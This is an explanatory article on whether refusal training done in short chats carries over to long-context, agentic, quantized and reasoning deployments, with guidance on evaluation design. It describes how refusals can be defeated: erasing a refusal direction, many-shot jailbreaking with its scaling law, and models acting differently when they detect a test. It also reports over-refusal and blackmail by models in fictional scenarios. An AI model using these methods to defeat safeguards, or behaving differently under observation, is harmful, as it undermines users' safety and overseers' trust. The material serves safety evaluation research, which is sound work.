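# Whether safety training done in cheap settings carries over to deployment

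## How refusal training is done and why its settings are cheaper than deployment

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens, many of them from the web. At that stage, it will continue a request for a phishing email about as readily as a request for a soup recipe. Safety training is the part of later training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful actions.

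Most refusal training takes place in short chats. People use the trained model on long documents, in long conversations, or to control a program that runs commands. A model's configuration is the combination of input length, number of turns, tools, numerical precision and amount of reasoning. A refusal transfers if it persists in a configuration that the training left out, which the training procedure does not guarantee.

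### From example refusals to rewards

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters until those responses become more probable. For a harmful prompt the good response is a refusal, and for an ordinary prompt it is an answer. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the objective as a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{benign}} \ell(x, \text{answer})$$

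Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the desired response a lower probability, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on safety and may make the model less useful.

A model can learn to refuse from few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs, which was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Too much safety data causes over-refusal, which means declining benign requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers tried to limit this by adding borderline prompts that look harmful but deserve an answer. A refusal rate (the share of requests a model declines) therefore means little unless it is reported separately for harmful and benign requests.

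The next stage trains the model on judgements about responses. In the classic version, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a second network (a preference model or reward model) to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. *RISA* (2026) traces the method's development from early experiments with learned rewards, through InstructGPT, which combined demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning, to direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta used DPO for Llama 3. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) report that the Chinese lab DeepSeek gave its R1 model a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with safe or unsafe labels, and that the smaller models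 DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's outputs have no documented safety training of their own.

Newer recipes replace many of the human comparisons with written rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes one in detail. A model receives Reflection's safety policy and a request, then produces several candidate answers, each with its reasoning. A judge model discards answers that help with harm or refuse something benign. Another model rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recites the policy. Reflection then removes the policy from the prompt before training on the result, so the trained model has to produce the reasoning without seeing the rules. Finally, Reflection uses reinforcement learning, in which a judge passes a response to a harmful request if it refuses or redirects, and a response to a harmless request only if it answers.

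Beam's results show that refusal behavior keeps changing from one training stage to the next. Reinforcement learning raised the safety-trained model's score on harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection then merged that model with a separately trained agentic one, which lowered the first figure by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. So a refusal rate measured before the last training stage is out of date by the end of training, even if the configuration stays the same.

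The training method matters as well as the data. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a form of preference optimization on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The choice of method changed how the models computed refusals internally, so a transfer result from one method may not hold for another.

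### Five differences between training and deployment

Input length is the easiest difference to document. Llama 3 can take in up to 128,000 tokens of text at once (its context window). In the supervised data for its general "helpfulness" training, the average example had 846 tokens. Long-context examples averaged about 38,000 tokens but made up only 0.11% of the mix. Meta explains that having people annotate such examples is largely impractical because reading them is slow and tedious, so it mostly generated them with earlier models. It did add safety examples for long inputs at the supervised stage, but it used only short examples in DPO after finding that this did not hurt long-context performance. That finding concerns how well the model does long tasks and is not direct evidence about refusals.

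The number of turns also differs. *RUBAS* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method designed for agent safety, limits each training conversation to four turns. By contrast, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained an agent for performance on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and its runs averaged 42.5 assistant turns.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. The software that supplies its instructions, tools and results is called a scaffold. For an agent, refusing means not making a tool call, perhaps halfway through a job. The refusal training in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used 160 short records with no tool definitions, calls or outputs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that nearly all of the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was also chat without tools.

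Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each of the model's numbers. Training commonly uses a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which people loosely call full precision. Deployment often involves quantization, storing the numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Reflection's formats for Beam are FP8, which uses eight bits, and NVFP4, which uses four.

The last difference is extended reasoning, the text a model generates to think a problem through before it answers. A model without it must start any refusal in the first words of its response. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that when a model does reason first, whether it refuses can be determined partway through the reasoning, and two reasoning traces for the same prompt can end in opposite outcomes.

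Several of these differences often occur together. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on safety preferences in bfloat16, with at most 2,048 tokens per example and reasoning switched off. Developers train in cheap configurations like this one because reproducing deployment would cost more. Current industrial practice is less extreme. Beam's safety reinforcement learning includes multi-turn conversations and agentic tasks, though most tasks are still single-turn.

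### What a token budget buys

Suppose a team has 30 million tokens for safety training. That is enough for 60,000 chats of 500 tokens each or 300 agent runs of 100,000 tokens each.

The loss is mostly in coverage. Llama 3's companion safety classifier sorts requests into 13 general hazard categories. If the budget is split evenly among them, each category gets about 4,600 chats or 23 agent runs. Those 23 runs would have to cover different phrasings, different tools, and the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which keep over-refusal down.

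A run of 100,000 tokens is fairly long. The AppWorld runs in *Explore More, Drift Less* averaged about 13,400 tokens, including the prompt. At that length, the same budget would cover about 2,200 runs, still 27 times fewer than the number of chats. The paper's full experiment used 259,200 runs and 3.47 billion tokens, which took about 2,690 GPU-hours (64 GPUs for 42 hours).

Token counts also understate the cost of training agents, because an agent needs an environment to act in, while a chat about a harmful request needs only a judge to score the reply. In *Sandman* (2026), the agent works on each software task in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computing environment, and the trainer then tests the agent's changes in a second sandbox. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives every coding run its own small virtual machine for as long as the run lasts.

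Slow runs can also hold up training. In the reinforcement learning of Beam's agentic half, the median run took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took over an hour. In about one training step in five, at least one contributing run had taken more than six hours. *WAR* (2026) explains that if the trainer waits for every run before updating the model, a few slow ones leave much of the hardware idle. Reflection avoided this by letting training continue while runs were still in progress, but this meant learning partly from outputs of older versions of the model.

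Reasoning takes a lot of computing even without tools. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating responses can take 70% of the computing in reinforcement learning when they are capped at 16,000 tokens. Adding 16,000 tokens of reasoning to a 500-token chat makes it 33 times as long, so 30 million tokens cover about 1,800 such examples.

Precision is an exception to this pattern, because full precision takes more computing resources than low precision. Beam's 501.3 billion parameters take up roughly 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about a quarter of that at four. *Before Retrieval Begins* kept its base models in a 4-bit format during fine-tuning, then merged the trained additions into the 16-bit version for testing. Training in one format saves work because the developer can train once and convert the result, rather than repeat the training for every format it serves. With open weights,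 the developer couldn't cover every format anyway, since other people can create new ones after the release.

### Why refusals might fail to transfer, and why they might not

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for failed safety training, which have become the standard account. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing means breaking an instruction or producing a very improbable continuation. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has capabilities on inputs that safety training never reached. For example, a model may have learned to read an unusual text encoding without ever having seen a refusal in it, so it can follow a request written in that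 encoding instead of refusing.

If the problem is coverage, more varied safety data should help. If the objectives conflict, more data of the same kind may not help, because the other objectives still favour compliance. Wei and colleagues also doubted that scale would fix either problem, and warned that larger models could worsen the mismatch between capabilities and safety training unless safety training broadened too.

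Long inputs and tool formats look like cases of mismatched generalization. An agent with firm instructions to finish its task looks more like a case of competing objectives. Quantization doesn't fit either category very well, because it changes the network, while the input can be exactly the kind that safety training covered.

Wei and colleagues tested the mismatched generalization hypothesis with attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support, also from attacks. Both used inputs chosen because they seemed likely to break the model, which is not why people give a model a forty-page contract or a folder of log files. The hypothesis predicts problems in ordinary deployment too, but attack results alone don't establish that they occur. Llama 3 offers a less adversarial hint. Meta found that its safety training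 in English did not readily carry over to other languages, and it had to collect safety data for each one.

The opposite hypothesis is that a model learns a general disposition, such as not helping people do harm, and keeps it in new settings. On this view, a model that learns the disposition in short chats doesn't need to learn it again elsewhere, much as a person who learns honesty at home doesn't need to be taught it again at work. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives some background for this idea by examining why AI assistants behave so much like human characters. If safety training determines the assistant's character, that character should stay the same when the assistant is given a terminal.

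Kutasov and colleagues found evidence that safety training in chat can carry over to tool use. They trained a model on 3 million tokens of chat in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas, and its rate of harmful actions fell sharply in tests where the model itself acted through tools. Those tests measure conduct such as blackmail in fictional scenarios, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model refuses harmful requests from users. The researchers also suspect that a model reverts to behavior learned in pretraining in situations where it has had little safety training, an idea close to mismatched generalization.

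The disposition a model learns from safety examples may depend on its earlier training. In a toy experiment, Anthropic gave two models different reasons for the same cheese preferences, affordability for one and American origin for the other. It then fine-tuned both on identical chats, and each model generalized according to the reason it had been given. If refusals work the same way, the same set of short chats could transfer well to deployment in one model and poorly in another.

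### The refusal direction

When a refusal disappears in a new configuration, the output alone doesn't reveal whether the network failed to register the harm or registered it and complied anyway. Researchers therefore also look inside. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, its activations, and one can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted:

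$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is an arrow pointing from "harmless" towards "harmful". The researchers computed one for every layer at each of several positions just after the instruction, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts, called the refusal direction. When they erased it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, including a question about the physical benefits of yoga. Both effects held in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

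*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, rather than a single one, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off with over-refusal. A result by Zhao and colleagues, summarized in *Minionese* (2026), is more useful for the question of transfer. They found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusing it, and that the harmfulness signal can survive when an attack suppresses refusal. A test in a new configuration could in principle check both. If the harmfulness signal is intact but the model no longer refuses, teaching it to recognize more kinds of harm is probably the wrong fix.

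This method also has trouble transferring between settings. Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction from single instructions in a plain chat format, which is among the easiest settings to run. When Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the technique to four reasoning models, erasing the direction increased harmful compliance less reliably than it had in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on benign reasoning tasks by 5–30%.

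## Designing a fair comparison between training and deployment settings

To test whether refusals transfer, an evaluator gives the same model the same requests in both the training and deployment configurations. This comparison is easy to confound. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested an open-weight Chinese model in a fictional scenario that tempts it to commit blackmail. The model committed blackmail in 4% of runs in one configuration and 22–26% in the other. But the first configuration used the developer's own service, with reasoning on and a content filter active, while the second used another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. The audit shows that configuration matters a lot, but it can't show which of these differences mattered.

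A procedure that avoids the problem has five steps:

1. List every difference between the two configurations. Besides input length, turns, tools, precision and reasoning, this includes the system prompt, the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token), the company hosting the model and any filter around it.
2. Hold the request fixed. The same request put to the same model in two configurations is a matched pair.
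3. Starting from the chat configuration, change one thing at a time.
4. Give every harmful request a benign counterpart and run it in the same configurations.
5. Test the full deployment configuration, because changes that do little separately may do more together.

It is hard to keep the request the same across settings. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. The chat versions never mention tools, while the other two ask for specific ones. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. Adding two conditions, the chat wording with tools and the tool wording without them, would separate these effects.

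Running one configuration twice also helps. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) included 120 harmless prompts that were byte-for-byte identical across conditions. Measured rates on these prompts differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and 0.83 at most, so larger differences elsewhere were unlikely to come from the test software. Responses to harmful requests near the model's threshold for refusing probably vary more between runs, so those requests need the same check.

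### Benign tasks as a check on ability

A model that cannot do a task looks safe, because failing a harmful task does no more damage than refusing it. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful and benign tasks with increasing amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. With 200,000 tokens of this padding, Grok 4 Fast scored zero on the benign tasks, so a low score on the harmful tasks at that length is not evidence about its safety training. Refusals can also rise as competence falls, so a higher refusal rate is ambiguous without the benign results.

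The benign tasks should demand the same skills as the harmful ones, with similar tools, a similar number of steps and inputs of similar length. Answering a short harmless question would show that the model can still handle simple requests, but not that it could have completed a ten-step fraud.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, and that automated safety judgments of such text are unreliable. When Gupta and colleagues altered their models' internal activations, they screened the outputs for repetitive or meaningless text and did not interpret the refusal rate of any condition where such text made up a quarter or more of the outputs.

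### The measures and what they miss

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests the model declines | Harmful steps taken before the refusal |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of benign requests the model declines | Benign tasks the model attempts and fails |
| Harm score | Average completion of harmful tasks, from 0 to 1 | Lack of ability |
| Unsafe-action rate | Share of runs on harmful requests with at least one forbidden action | Low use of tools |
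| Conditioned divergence | Of the requests refused in chat, the share that lead to an unsafe action when tools are present | Requests the model already accepted in chat |

For conditioned divergence, let $R$ be the set of harmful requests that the model refuses in chat, and let $U$ be the set that lead to an unsafe action when the model has tools. Then

$$D = \frac{|R \cap U|}{|R|}$$

Dividing by $|R|$ stops a model from scoring well merely because it refuses little in chat and so has few refusals to lose.

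The main weakness of the refusal rate is that it counts late refusals the same as early ones. In the test that Hadeliya and colleagues used, a judge marks a run as refused even if the model declines after several tool calls, while a separate rubric gives credit for the steps already completed. The same run can therefore count as a refusal and still add to the harm score. This happened in only a small share of the refused tasks, but the share grew with longer inputs, especially for Grok 4 Fast. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that refusal rates were markedly higher over the full task than at the first step. Both rates are valid, so an evaluator should record the step at which each refusal came and what the agent had done by then.

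A model can have a low unsafe-action rate simply because it rarely uses tools. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, so its low rate on harmful requests mostly reflected low tool use in general. Reporting the share of runs with any tool call, and the share of those runs that were unsafe, alongside the unsafe-action rate makes this visible.

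Low tool use also lowers conditioned divergence, and that measure has two further weaknesses. First, the set $R$ differs between models. If one model refuses only the most blatant requests and another also refuses borderline ones, their divergences describe different requests. Second, some of the apparent loss in a new configuration may be chance variation. For example, if a model refuses every request with 90% probability in every configuration, and the evaluator resends the refused requests from one chat run in chat, the model will fail to refuse about a tenth of them. Sending each request several times in chat gives a baseline for this variation.

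### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator sends 400 harmful requests to a model in chat and again in its deployment configuration:

| | Refused in deployment | Not refused in deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in chat | 346 | 34 | 380 |
| Not refused in chat | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

The refusal rate falls only from 95% to 88%, but the number of requests the model fails to refuse rises from 20 to 48, a factor of 2.4. If each of the 34 requests that the model refused only in chat led to an unsafe action, and no others in the top row did, conditioned divergence would be 34/380, or 8.9%.

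Could chance explain the drop? The 360 requests with the same outcome in both configurations don't help to answer this. The other 40 do. If the configuration made no difference, each of the 40 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and a split of 34 to 6 would be very unlikely. McNemar's statistic expresses this as

$$\frac{(34-6)^2}{34+6} = \frac{784}{40} = 19.6$$

Values above 3.84 occur about 5% of the time by chance, and a value of 19.6 or more about once in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 4 to 10 percentage points. If there are only a few disagreements, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead of using this approximation.

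Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would give a statistic of only 12.6, because it ignores the matching between them. To use the matching, the evaluator has to save the outcome of every request. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety? (2026)* kept only the total number of refusals in each run of 50 requests, so nobody can tell which requests a model refused repeatedly.

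The number of pairs needed depends mostly on the size of the drop. If a tenth of requests change outcome between configurations, as here, about 160 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of seven percentage points. Detecting a drop of two percentage points takes about 2,000 pairs.

A model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the others, so five rewordings are not five independent pieces of evidence. Gupta and colleagues therefore grouped their 384 matched harmful requests per model into 128 sets of related prompts, and estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole sets at random. The 95% intervals extended up to nine points either side of the conditioned divergence, which is wide for a test of that size.

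Testing many models also produces false alarms. Nayan and colleagues made 140 comparisons, from 35 models and four alternative framings of each request. At a 5% threshold, about seven of these would look significant even if framing had no effect, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they call significant.

### When a test finds no failures

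Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p \approx 0.01$. The true failure rate could therefore still be about 1%, and a service that receives a million harmful requests could fail 10,000 times. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is about three divided by the number of trials, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

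For no failures in 100 requests, Agarwal's audit gives an upper limit of 3.6% on the failure rate rather than 3%, because it uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious. Either limit applies only to requests like the ones tested, so testing 300 variations of one phishing email gives little evidence about how the model handles a request for a weapon.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows a useful way to report a test that finds no failures. The team, from the research organization FAR.AI, searched for jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat refusals) that worked across a whole category of harm and found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The team then calculated the minimum an attacker using the same search would probably have to spend to find one, rather than calling the models secure.

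### Testing combinations

The evaluator has to test combinations of settings, because changing one at a time cannot reveal how they interact. For example, tools could be harmless in a short chat but weaken refusals after a long history. Five differences with two settings each (short or long input, few or many turns, tools or none, high or low precision, reasoning on or off) make $2^5 = 32$ combinations. At 400 requests per combination, that is 12,800 runs, some of them very long.

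For most purposes, the evaluator can run just 16 of the 32 cells. To choose them, the evaluator codes each difference as −1 for its chat setting and +1 for its deployment setting, then keeps the cells whose five codes multiply to +1. Each setting then appears in eight cells, which are split evenly between the two settings of every other difference. The main effect of tools is the average refusal rate in the eight cells with tools minus the average in the eight without. The interaction between tools and input length is the effect of tools on long inputs minus their effect on short ones.

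These 16 cells can estimate 16 quantities: one overall average, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. The design assumes that effects needing three or more differences at once are negligible, because it has no cells left to estimate them separately. If they are not negligible, part of an effect that requires long input, tools and low precision together would be mistaken for an interaction between the number of turns and reasoning.

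This half includes the full deployment configuration, whose codes are all +1, but leaves out plain chat, whose five −1s multiply to −1. The evaluator should therefore add plain chat as a seventeenth cell. This provides the matched pairs for the overall comparison. It also allows a partial check on the assumption, because the refusal rate observed in plain chat can be compared with the rate the estimated effects predict.

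The plan needs 6,800 runs. Changing one thing at a time needs only 2,400, but each effect is estimated from 800 runs instead of 6,400, and interactions can't be measured. If a team can't run all 17 cells, it's probably best to test plain chat and full deployment first, then look for the cause only if the results differ.

Gupta and colleagues could run all 576 combinations of their six factors because their prompts were short and each run ended with a single response. Timm and colleagues had more than 100 million possible combinations of jailbreak techniques. They sampled 1,000 at random and had an expert design 500 more. They screened all 1,500 with tests that needed few resources, then ran those that passed on the full set of requests.

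### Errors by automated judges

Evaluators usually classify responses with software because people can't read thousands of them for every experimental condition. The simplest method searches for phrases such as "I can't help." Nayan and colleagues compared this with using a language model as a judge. On the original prompts, the two methods nearly agreed, with average compliance with harmful requests at 17.9% by keyword search and 18.0% by the judge model. When the prompt stated that the situation was real, the judge model's figure fell to 12.2%, while the keyword figure fell only to 17.3%. In the 140 comparisons, the keyword search detected one significant effect and the judge model detected 21. A classification method can therefore be accurate in one setting and still miss a change between settings.

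Judge models also make mistakes, and not always in the same direction. The judge used by Timm and colleagues matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the safe responses but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, including a third of those in biology. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones.

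If $f$ is the share of safe responses that a judge wrongly flags and $m$ is the share of harmful ones it misses, one can correct an observed rate of harmful responses:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

An observed rate of 10% becomes 10.4% when corrected with the error rates from Timm and colleagues. With those from *SARSteer*, it becomes negative, which means that false alarms alone could account for the 10%. These corrections are only illustrative because both teams chose their samples to cover particular groups of responses, which can change the error rates.

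If the judge has the same error rates in both configurations, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by $1 - f - m$. With the error rates from Timm and colleagues, a true drop of seven points would appear as about five. If the error rates differ, the judge's mistakes can create a gap where none exists or hide a real one. The best check is for people to label a sample from each configuration without knowing which one it came from.

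A judge's errors are likely to differ between configurations. Hadeliya and colleagues found that their usual judge missed GPT-5's refusals, because GPT-5 often proposes a harmless alternative instead of saying no, and had to switch to a stronger judge with stricter instructions. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that inserting a sentence that sounds like a refusal into a harmful response can make a safety classifier label it harmless. A configuration in which the model complies but adds more warnings could therefore look safer only because of the warnings.

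The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels to test four judges on responses to harmful requests, many of them disguised by jailbreaks. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the response. But people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify, so the result probably understates the judges' accuracy on a typical mix of responses.

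The same audit found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, which weakens the common practice of validating one model's judgments by their agreement with another's. Gupta and colleagues validated their refusal classifier, Claude Opus 5, by showing that it agreed with Claude Fable 5 on 97.4% of 538 examples. Two models from the same developer could make the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't a substitute for human labels. Their measure of unsafe actions avoids this problem by using 20 fixed rules, each of which checks a tool call for something specific, such as a missing authorization. However, the rules also flag 1.4–3.4% of benign runs, and they can't catch an unsafe action that no rule covers.

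### Refusals that come from the provider

Testing a model through a company's API (the interface that lets other programs use it) often means testing the company's filters too. *UniSAFE* (2026) distinguishes system-level refusals, where the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model itself declines. Agarwal found that Kimi K3 appeared to refuse 70% of benign requests through its developer's service but only 4% when run from the released weights. Most of the apparent refusals through the service were empty replies, which Agarwal attributes to the filter. Reasoning was also on in one test and off in the other, but that difference seems unlikely to explain so many empty replies.

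Evaluators score empty replies in opposite ways. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, count them as refusals, while Gupta and colleagues count them as non-refusals. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that a missing answer does not prove a refusal, because the model may have failed to process the request. Reporting empty replies and errors in a separate category is better because it lets readers see how much they affect the result.

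Zhang and colleagues show how to separate a filter's refusals from the model's when the evaluator controls both. Their filter replaced the model's reply with a fixed sentence, so they counted exact matches to that sentence as the filter's refusals and had a judge look for refusals in the rest. When the filter read the disguised requests that an attacker would send, it produced 41–45% of all refusals. When the harmful text was inside an image, which this filter couldn't read, it produced none. It produced 99% in a test that let it read the original, undisguised request, which no real filter could do. Reporting only the total number of refusals would attribute all of them to the filter in each case.

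Whether to remove the filter depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company deciding whether to release a hosted service should test it with its filter, because users will encounter both. To learn whether the training transferred, the evaluator needs to test the model alone, or at least use the same filter in both configurations. Using the same filter may still not be enough, since a filter that catches a request in a short chat might miss it in a long tool log. Hadeliya and colleagues accessed their models through outside providers and say they cannot fully separate the effects of the providers' filters from the models' behavior.

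### Models that recognize a test

A model may also refuse more because it notices it is being tested. If short benchmark questions look more like tests than deployment does, this could create a difference in refusal rates between configurations that is not caused by input length or tools.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes mixed evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's stated recognition of a test had little causal effect on its benchmark behavior, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusal rates in Kimi K2.5.

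The type of test a model thinks it faces seems to matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it concluded in its reasoning that it was being tested on following instructions than when it concluded that its boundaries were being tested. Most of this difference may be correlation, since a more alarming request suggests a safety test. When the researchers compared continuations with and without the sentence about testing boundaries, including it raised refusals by only about four points.

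In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. When they held those neurons at their normal levels, mentions of a test almost disappeared. In the model QwQ-32B, refusals fell as well, but the loss of the mentions explained only 4–10% of that fall. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that lies along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals came back while mentions of a test stayed rare. So the same neurons contribute to both behaviors, and a drop in refusals after suppressing test recognition doesn't prove that the model was refusing because it recognized a test.

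Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't solve the problem either. In the experiment by Nayan and colleagues, average compliance with harmful requests fell by 4.8 points when the model was told that a grader would assess its response, and by 5.8 points when it was told that the situation was real. Either statement may simply make the model more careful. An evaluator who adds one of them to only one configuration introduces another difference between the configurations.

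A better approach is to make the requests and surroundings in both configurations resemble real use, then count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test in each. If the counts are similar, test recognition is a less likely explanation for a gap in refusals, but it can't be ruled out, because a model may recognize a test without writing so. The counts also don't predict behavior very well. In Agarwal's audit, Kimi K3 mentioned being tested in 98% of runs of a murder scenario and 91% of runs of the blackmail scenario, but it took the harmful action in none of the murder runs and about a quarter of the blackmail runs.

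## Testing against many in-context examples of harmful compliance

Many-shot jailbreaking is the clearest known case of refusals that hold in short chats but fail in long prompts. The prompt contains a made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and it ends with the harmful request the attacker wants answered. Each made-up exchange is called a shot. A safety-trained model usually refuses the final request after a handful of shots, but many models have complied with the same request after hundreds.

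The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word. Similarly, a list of harmful questions with helpful answers can lead the model to answer the next harmful question. Long versions of the attack only became practical during 2023, when the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions.

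### Results on Claude 2.0 and its contemporaries

In the main study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of exchanges, shuffled them, and sent them to Claude 2.0 as a single prompt with a final request. That request was either a harmful one about a subject such as weapons or disinformation, a yes/no question that probes for traits like psychopathy, or a harmless question that followed examples of an assistant insulting the user. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. For the harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest prompts tested. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Mistral 7B.

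Those models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but one side experiment still matters for test design. Claude 2.0 kept refusing requests about deception when every example was about discrimination. But when the examples came from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as it did with examples of deception. A test built from one narrow set of examples could therefore miss the vulnerability.

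### The power law

Refusal rates are a blunt measure when failures are rare. If the chance of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with 400 requests will probably show no failures either way. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the model gave to particular harmful answers, which reveals changes long before any failure appears. With $n$ shots in the prompt, they found

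$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C n^{-a} + K$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the harmful answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over requests and sets of examples. The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and $K$ is the lower limit it approaches as the number of examples in the prompt grows.

If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

$$\log(-\mathbb{E}[\log P]) = \log C - a \log n$$

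The intercept, $\log C$, is the height of the line at one shot, so it reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is in a short prompt. The exponent $a$ is the steepness, or how quickly further examples wear the refusal down. Solving the original equation for the number of shots that brings the left side down to some target $T$ gives

$$n^* = \left(\frac{C}{T-K}\right)^{1/a}$$

If $K$ is at least as large as $T$, no finite number of shots is enough.

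Suppose $K = 0$, $a = 0.3$ and $C$ is four times the target. The table shows what happens if training either doubles $C$ or halves $a$. The token counts assume 270 tokens per shot, roughly the average when 256 shots take up 70,000 tokens.

| | $C/T$ | $a$ | Shots needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 0.3 | 102 | 28,000 |
| Training doubles $C$ | 8 | 0.3 | 1,024 | 280,000 |
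| Training halves $a$ | 4 | 0.15 | 10,300 | 2.8 million |

Doubling $C$ makes the attack ten times longer, which is too long for a 128,000-token window but still fits in a million-token one. Halving $a$ would make it too long for both. Protection that comes only from $C$ is also easier to lose. Anil and colleagues found that adding a second jailbreak technique to the examples could shorten the prompt an attacker needs. If that technique halved $C$ here, the attacker would again need only 102 shots.

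To find the target $T$, the evaluator has to sample real responses at several lengths and see where on the curve compliance begins. The formula doesn't give $T$, because a model that would comply can still assign a low probability to one particular answer, since it might word its own answer differently.

### What training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of Claude models. Both methods raised the intercept, making harmful answers less likely in short prompts, but neither reduced the exponent. A developer who tested only short prompts would have seen safety training working well but learned very little about prompts with 256 shots.

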